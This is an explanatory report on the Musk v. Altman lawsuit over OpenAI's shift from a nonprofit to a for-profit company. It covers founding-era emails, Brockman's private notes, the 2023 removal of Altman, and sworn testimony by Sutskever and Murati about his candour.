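# Musk v. OpenAI and the sworn testimony about Sam Altman's conduct

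## OpenAI's charitable mission and what Musk sued over

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about whether the leaders of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, betrayed the charity it grew out of. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped found that charity in 2015. In 2024 he sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, along with many OpenAI companies. He later added Microsoft, a major investor in them. Musk claimed that he had given money to a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had used it to build a business for private gain. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Before and during the trial, both sides had to hand over private emails and notes, and several OpenAI insiders answered questions under oath about Altman's honesty.

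### The promise of 2015

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who left Google for the project, led the group that set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. In the announcement three days later, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk became co-chairs. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the announcement on the day of its release, including a statement that AI should spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible", without "safely".

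The founders chose a charity largely because of Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI laboratories. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the case, summarised their discussions in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), published by FindLaw. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as wide as a person's, and agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. A company owes its shareholders a return, and the founders feared what pursuing that return would do to a technology this powerful, so they chose a charity, which has no shareholders.

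OpenAI made the promise legally in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state of Delaware. Under it, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing the technology for anyone to use, and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI gave itself more by replacing "open source" with "distribute" in an amended certificate, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in its motion to end the case before trial.

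### What Musk gave, and when he left

Reports put Musk's donations at either $38 million or $44 million. The smaller figure is better documented. According to the judge's order, it consists of $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that the larger figure comes from the first version of Musk's lawsuit, in which he claimed to have given more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. The smaller figure covers the same years, so the period does not explain the gap. By January 2026, Musk's own lawyers were using a figure of about $38 million. The News reported that they described this as 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in total charitable contributions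 from 2016 to 2020, of which $38 million is a little under 30%.

At trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told Musk that he had pledged $1 billion and given $38 million. Musk answered that his reputation had value too, and that his money and other contributions together exceeded $100 million (Ruwitch, 2026). In a 2023 post on X, he had claimed to have donated $100 million outright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Savitt's comparison was a little unfair to Musk, because the $1 billion in the 2015 announcement was a joint commitment by a group of funders that also included Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business.

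Musk gave most of this money to OpenAI indirectly. He gave first through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor only recommends where it should go. OpenAI later based one of its main defences on this arrangement.

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, a few months after the founders fell out over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and he continued to pay the organization's rent. His last payment is dated 14 September 2020.

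### From charity to public benefit corporation

The nonprofit never closed. What changed was how much of OpenAI it still contained.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. OpenAI called it a capped-profit company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the subsidiary. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. An OpenAI representative testified that the total cap was "north of $250 billion", so investors and employees could receive more than that amount before the excess went to the nonprofit. OpenAI then moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the new company.

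Microsoft supplied much of the capital. The judge's order gives the terms of its three largest investments:

| Date | Microsoft paid in | Limit on what it could take out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from 2025 |

Another $750 million followed in late 2024. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the sole right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source that model. This term mattered as much to Musk's argument as the money, because it put a commercial contract in conflict with the aim written into the 2015 certificate.

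In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after protests from former employees and others. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, turned the for-profit into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. At that date it held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. According to Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices oversee charities, negotiated with OpenAI over the change and did not object to it. She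 did not let the jury hear about their decisions.

At a valuation of around $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion on paper, roughly a thousand times what donors had given by 2020. But the nonprofit no longer did the research itself, and others owned nearly three quarters of the company that did.

### The suit

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. His state-court *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and that it would be open source unless safety required otherwise. He dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and replaced most of the board that had dismissed Altman that November. He also alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence.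 The main claim was breach of contract. Musk withdrew the case on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. Fortune (2024) reported that he gave no explanation.

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court and with a different leading theory, fraud. The federal *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) called the affair "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and listed 15 claims. It alleged that Altman had courted Musk by promising a nonprofit and had never meant to keep that promise. An amended version in November 2024 raised the number of claims to 26. The later versions also added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI, Musk's own AI company, as a second plaintiff. xAI competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this, describing the suit as the work of "a frustrated commercial competitor".

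Most of the 26 claims never reached the jury. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half early on, including express breach of contract, racketeering, false advertising and self-dealing. She deferred the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk to a second phase. In October 2025 Musk dropped what remained of his contract theory. On 15 January 2026 the judge ruled that the four remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman could go to trial, along with one against Microsoft for aiding the alleged wrongdoing. On the Friday before jury selection, she granted Musk's request to "streamline" the case. According to Fortune (2026), that left two claims for trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

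The fraud claims were no longer in the case, so Musk did not have to prove that anyone had knowingly lied to him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* nevertheless reports testimony that repeatedly returned to whether Altman and Musk deserved trust.

### What the claims meant

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use property given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose, and Musk argued that his donations had created one. A gift to a hospital specifically for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for an institution's general purposes does not. OpenAI said that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it remain open source. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had indicated as early as March 2025 that the whole case would depend on whether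 Musk's donations had created a trust.

Unjust enrichment is a claim that a defendant kept a benefit that fairness requires it to give back. In this case, the benefit was whatever part of the for-profit's value had grown out of Musk's contributions. The claim rested on much the same account of events as the charitable trust claim, but it did not depend on a charitable trust existing.

Musk could be right about all of this and still lose. He needed standing, a person's right to bring a particular claim to court. Attorneys general usually enforce charitable trusts, and OpenAI argued that a donor who had given through intermediaries had no remaining say over the money. The judge disagreed and let him proceed. He also had to meet the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim, which often runs from when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong. Because he filed in August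 2024, a three-year limit ruled out claims over anything he knew of, or should have known of, before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which moved that date to August 2022.

Much of the evidence came out through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from outsiders. Without it, the files in which Brockman wrote about OpenAI's structure in 2017 would probably have stayed private. Discovery also included depositions of Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, in which lawyers questioned them under oath outside the courtroom and recorded their answers for use in the case.

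The Oakland jury was advisory, so the judge could adopt or reject its verdict. Courts seldom use advisory juries. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which reviews the judge's decision instead.

### What Musk asked for

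By the eve of the trial, Musk was asking the court to order the defendants to pay up to $134 billion to the nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and to undo the October 2025 restructuring so that OpenAI became a nonprofit research organisation again. In January his lawyers had presented the money as compensation for Musk, and he first asked in April for it to go to the nonprofit. That request suits a charitable trust claim better, because charitable trust law is meant to protect the charity's purpose, not to compensate donors.

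The $134 billion is the top of a range that starts at about $79 billion. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, traced the figure to C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist Musk's side hired as an expert witness. Wazzan estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk, based on Musk's share of the early funding, the equity a 2017 planning table would have given him, his stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial help. He then applied those percentages to what he counted as the defendants' wrongful gains. His range implies gains of roughly $160 billion to $180 billion, well below the roughly $500 billion at which investors then valued the whole company. Some coverage of the trial put the claim at $150 billion, but the $134 billion in Musk's January filing is the figure with a traceable calculation behind it.

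Wazzan's estimate is still very uncertain. The stake Musk negotiated years later in a different company is weak evidence of what his donations did for OpenAI, and Wazzan assumed that the defendants were liable. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude the estimate. She refused, but only because she found his method reliable enough for a jury to hear, and she said that whether she agreed with him was not the issue.

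On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as her own the same day and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

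## What the founding-era emails and private notes show

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders agreed is what they wrote at the time. Nearly all of it became public because one side released it to support its argument. On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) published a handful of his emails in a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. OpenAI wanted to show that he had supported a for-profit himself, as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. Musk's lawyers later attached a larger set of emails to his court filings. When he asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion, OpenAI (2024) responded on 13 December with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline with more emails and text messages.

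Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's private notes in a filing. OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), posted the day after the judge sent the case to trial. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, on the forum LessWrong, puts the emails in date order and marks which ones came from OpenAI's posts. Readers still see only what each side's lawyers selected, and some passages are redacted. The record of the meetings and phone calls is mostly Brockman's notes.

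### Purpose and openness, 2015 and 2016

Altman emailed Musk on 25 May 2015 to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor which Altman then ran. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked. A month later he proposed a five-person board and an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

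In November Musk questioned the structure, writing, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI opens its December 2024 timeline with this line as proof that he questioned the nonprofit from the start. The timeline's summary leaves out the preceding sentence, in which Musk objected that paying staff a nonprofit salary plus YC stock would muddle their incentives, but the full email appears further down the same page.

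Two days later Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On 8 December he sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening, which described a nonprofit with no obligation to make money. Tushnet (2025) noted in *court holds Elon Musk couldn't be deceived by statements he coauthored* that Gonzalez Rogers later dismissed his false advertising claim under California law partly because he had "helped author" the statements that he said had misled him. The draft is more useful to his charitable trust claim, because it is evidence that he and Altman described the charity's purpose in the same terms just before he began to give.

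The emails are much less helpful to Musk on open source. On 2 January 2016 he forwarded a warning, from someone whose name is blacked out, that publishing advanced AI could be dangerous. Sutskever answered that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

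In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI ended the Sutskever quotation there. The rest of his sentence called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment purposes in the short and possibly the medium term. Even with those words restored, the exchange is hard to reconcile with a fixed condition that OpenAI remain open source, as are two others. In March 2016, Brockman showed Musk a draft answer to *Wired* stating that giving away all research might not be best in the longer term, and Musk wrote "Sounds good". In April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft charter predicting that OpenAI would publish less for safety and security reasons, and Musk wrote "Sounds fine".

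### The for-profit Musk wanted

By mid-2017 the founders thought donations would not pay for their plans. Sutskever wrote on 12 July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, at an initial cost of about $12 million. He thought AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion in hardware. The next day Brockman reported a conversation in which Musk said that a nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk called the result "the triggering event" for the next step.

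They then argued for six weeks about who would run the new company. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI, told him on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

The evidence that Musk wanted a majority of the shares is a text message of 4 September that described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50% to 60%. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. Either way, someone else was reporting what Musk wanted.

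In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman together appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 members, and he put his eventual influence at 25%. OpenAI accuses him in a timeline heading of demanding "absolute control", and its summary under that heading quotes his words about initial control without "but this will change quickly". Musk's written proposal was for temporary control, though his co-founders doubted that he would give it up.

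Two days later Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI maintains that Musk instructed him to do this and that the company was to be OpenAI's new form.

Musk's lawyers shortened a quotation more misleadingly than OpenAI did in any of its own cuts. They told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes of the September 2017 call that OpenAI published, Musk used the phrase to describe the for-profit, asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a B-corp or C-corp. (The founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation.) He added that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". Gonzalez Rogers also used the shortened phrase in her account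 of the facts in her January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, writing that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

Altman told the jury that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI had made the same claim about the children in January, from recollection and without quoting a note from the time. Brockman gave another reason for refusing Musk, testifying that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid", which made the others doubt he had the patience to run the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026).

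### "Honest Thoughts" and the ultimatum

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want this, but that during the negotiation he had shown them how important control was to him. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

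They had a different complaint about Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve, and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and asked how it connected to his political goals. However, in the part addressed to Musk, they wrote that Altman had stood his ground on control while they had been ready to drop the question. Sutskever therefore already had doubts about Altman six years before his memo, though in 2017 they were about Altman's motives and he put them to Altman directly.

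The two men also criticised themselves, admitting that the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions and that they had not spoken their "full truth during the negotiation".

Musk answered in nine minutes. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. In a second message he withdrew the for-profit terms they had been discussing. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

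On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. She reported that Altman was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit". These messages are the core of Musk's case that his co-founders reassured him. They describe a preference, along with a guarantee that Brockman and Sutskever had yet to give. OpenAI says the two never gave it. By its account, Musk asked in October for two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit staff away, and Brockman and Sutskever did not accept.

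### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept electronic notes for himself, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. Musk's side relied most on entries from two dates.

In September 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon". He asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics". OpenAI left this entry out of its January 2026 post, though it promised readers the surrounding context. At trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about the $1 billion line and asked why he had not given most of his gains to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The entry is good evidence that money was one of his motives,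 but he and Sutskever had already admitted this to Musk, in milder words, in "Honest Thoughts".

The notes of 6 November are more serious. They begin with a conversation in which Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board, but told Brockman and Sutskever that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp".

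Brockman then considered what they could tell Musk. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans. In the next lines of OpenAI's version, he wrote that the statement must instead be "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI has the stronger argument on this passage, because Brockman was trying to avoid making a promise he might break.

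OpenAI has a weaker answer to the passage that follows. "[T]he true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a nasty fight. He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted a for-profit without him. Brockman was predicting Musk's response to something they had not yet done. But OpenAI also claims that their preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" from Musk. If Musk already knew about it, Brockman had little reason to expect that he would be right to call them dishonest.

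They then met Musk and told him they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. He doubted that donors would give $10 billion but encouraged them to try. Afterwards Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting to a B-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, linked the entry to discussions about removing Musk from the board, which the others decided not to do. That explains the word "steal", but Brockman's next sentence is about converting. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit".

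On the stand, Brockman described the diary entries as expressions of frustration, not a concrete plan. Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The published emails are barely consistent with that testimony. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "[t]ry our best to remain a non-profit".

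### The Tesla proposal

That email was a reply to one in which Musk had called OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In the same message he refused to support an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens that the founders had considered for raising money. He could think of only two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. Expanding OpenAI would need many more donations. OpenAI's timeline reduces this to the claim that OpenAI would fail "unless we merged into Tesla".

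Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending and should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Under this plan, Tesla would use OpenAI's expertise to build self-driving cars, and sales of the cars would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February 2018 with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". They declined the plan, and Musk left the board that month. In December he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

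Musk was willing to put OpenAI's research inside a company that owed its shareholders a return. Brockman testified that Musk planned to keep an AGI project there secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", as quoted in *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026).

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote an email that supports Musk's account of what donors expected. Scott had seen Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing at the donors' intentions, but he wrote six years before Musk's lawsuit and had no stake in it.

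### Whether the gifts had conditions

Musk had no written contract. When Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). Musk testified in his deposition to the two conditions he claimed, and said he agreed to keep funding OpenAI after the 2017 dispute once he understood that its nonprofit, open-source mission continued.

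According to OpenAI's October 2025 motion, however, its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations of this kind. Its 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. OpenAI also argued that Musk could not impose conditions because he gave through intermediaries.

The judge did not accept that this settled the matter. Citing Birchall's deposition, she noted that no one had identified a case where an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's money as directed. She also held that a donor's condition can count even if it only requires a charity to remain what it already is. In March 2025 she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and in January 2026 she left the question for trial.

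No document decided the trial. On 30 April, after Musk's three days on the stand, lawyers questioned Birchall about restrictions on the donations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" had emerged by 11 May.

### Whether both accounts can be true

Musk's argument has four steps:

1. Altman and Brockman accepted his money for a charity.
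2. When he threatened to stop paying, they assured him that OpenAI would remain one.
3. Privately, they meant to create a for-profit without him.
4. They therefore knowingly broke the terms on which he gave.

OpenAI's argument also has four:

1. Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit.
2. He turned against the idea when the others refused him control.
3. His gifts had no conditions.
4. OpenAI therefore owed him nothing when it created a for-profit later.

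The emails strongly support OpenAI's account of 2017. Even the blogger thezvi, who elsewhere considers Altman "inconsistently candid", finds Altman's version of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's in *OpenAI #16*. But Musk's wish for a for-profit in the summer does not release other people from an assurance they gave in the autumn, especially after he had withdrawn his own proposal and said he would fund only a nonprofit. If his gifts did create a trust, it protected a charitable purpose, and his willingness to commercialise the work could not cancel that purpose.

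Musk's account is weakest on intent. Brockman's notes show that he and Sutskever preferred a for-profit but were unsure whether to pursue one. They had ranked a well-funded nonprofit second, ahead of quitting. There is less evidence against Altman. He offered to "figure out the b-corp" more than six weeks after writing that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and he may have meant both.

An emailed assurance also does not necessarily create a trust, which depends on the terms of a gift when the donor makes it. Musk made his $5 million quarterly payments before the assurances of September 2017. Afterwards he paid only rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board. Whether the earlier and larger sum created a trust depends on what he and his co-founders understood in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 he was ready to move the work into a company he controlled, which is some evidence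 that he did not then think his gifts forbade it. Brockman's notes, the most quoted evidence in the case, are of little help in establishing that earlier understanding, and bore most directly on the fraud claims that Musk had dropped.

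## What Sutskever and other insiders said under oath about Altman

Sutskever's doubts about Altman in 2017 stayed among the founders, but six years later he helped dismiss him. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave the public no examples. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted for the removal along with the three directors who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Brockman from the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

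Altman's removal lasted five days. About 700 employees demanded his return, and Microsoft offered to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff. By Monday, Sutskever had changed sides. He said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman came back on condition that the old board leave. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, but D'Angelo kept his.

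Musk's lawsuit required several of these people to explain their actions under oath. The magistrate judge handling discovery ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant to the case, so lawyers for both sides could ask about it.

### The memo

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, posted on LessWrong, contains 27 pages of excerpts from a transcript at least 353 pages long. Nearly half of those pages are questioning by OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, who was trying to weaken the memo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had already taken Sutskever through parts of the memo, but most of that questioning is missing, so the excerpts show more of Eddy's challenge to the memo than of its contents.

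In autumn 2023 Sutskever sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo about Altman, much of it screenshots. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this was his view at the time, and answered "Termination" when Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Sutskever had already described his concerns to the three directors in person. When one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, he compiled the memo. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman.

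Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal was not feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had gathered evidence for about a year. But in the deposition he described thinking about removal for a year and putting together a memo when asked.

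### How much Sutskever knew himself

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, as did several of its claims. For example, the memo stated that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated something Murati had told him about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, without asking Brockman.

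The memo named other colleagues as witnesses and suggested that the directors talk to some of them. Sutskever had not spoken to the ones Eddy asked him about, and he did not know of any director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati gave him.

Sutskever did have direct knowledge of one episode in the released pages. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When Eddy asked whether he perceived that as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected and threatened to end the questioning. Eddy moved on without an answer.

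Sutskever also criticised the board. He called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". That autumn he had told Altman that he supported removing Toner as a director, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. None of this amounts to withdrawing the accusation. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), he testified at trial that he had backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, which is a reason to want Altman back even if the memo was right.

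### His interests, and the Anthropic talks

Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, but in the deposition he refused to give its value, on his lawyer's instruction. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge then ordered him to hand over the memo and sit for a second deposition about the stake. He resisted, calling the order an invasion of his financial privacy, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. At trial he put the stake at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, since he had received no bills and said, "I don't know who else it would be."

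Both interests make Sutskever's testimony against Altman more believable, because he had a great deal to lose if Musk won and the court broke up OpenAI. His own AI company, Safe Superintelligence, gives him a motive to testify against Altman, but he founded it in 2024, after he wrote the memo.

Eddy also asked about Anthropic, whose leaders include Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had worked at OpenAI. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors held a call with the Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive.

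Toner answered on social media that "[t]his part is false". According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors. She did not deny that there was a call. She and Sutskever sat on the same board that weekend but remember its mood differently. This is a reason for some caution about his memory of other people's positions, but it has little bearing on what he wrote about Altman weeks earlier.

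### One allegation, from witness to witness

The memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release, and "Jason" was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The charge was that Altman had misstated the legal team's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, needed the DSB's review.

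Sutskever knew of this only through Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he told Eddy. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model could skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Kwon (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

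This is the best-supported allegation of a false statement in the testimony, because Murati heard what Altman said and asked the lawyer he was citing. Altman may still have misunderstood his legal team, and Kwon's sworn account would be the best way to find out. Altman denied in general terms that he had been dishonest. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports no specific answer about Kwon or the safety board in its account of his cross-examination.

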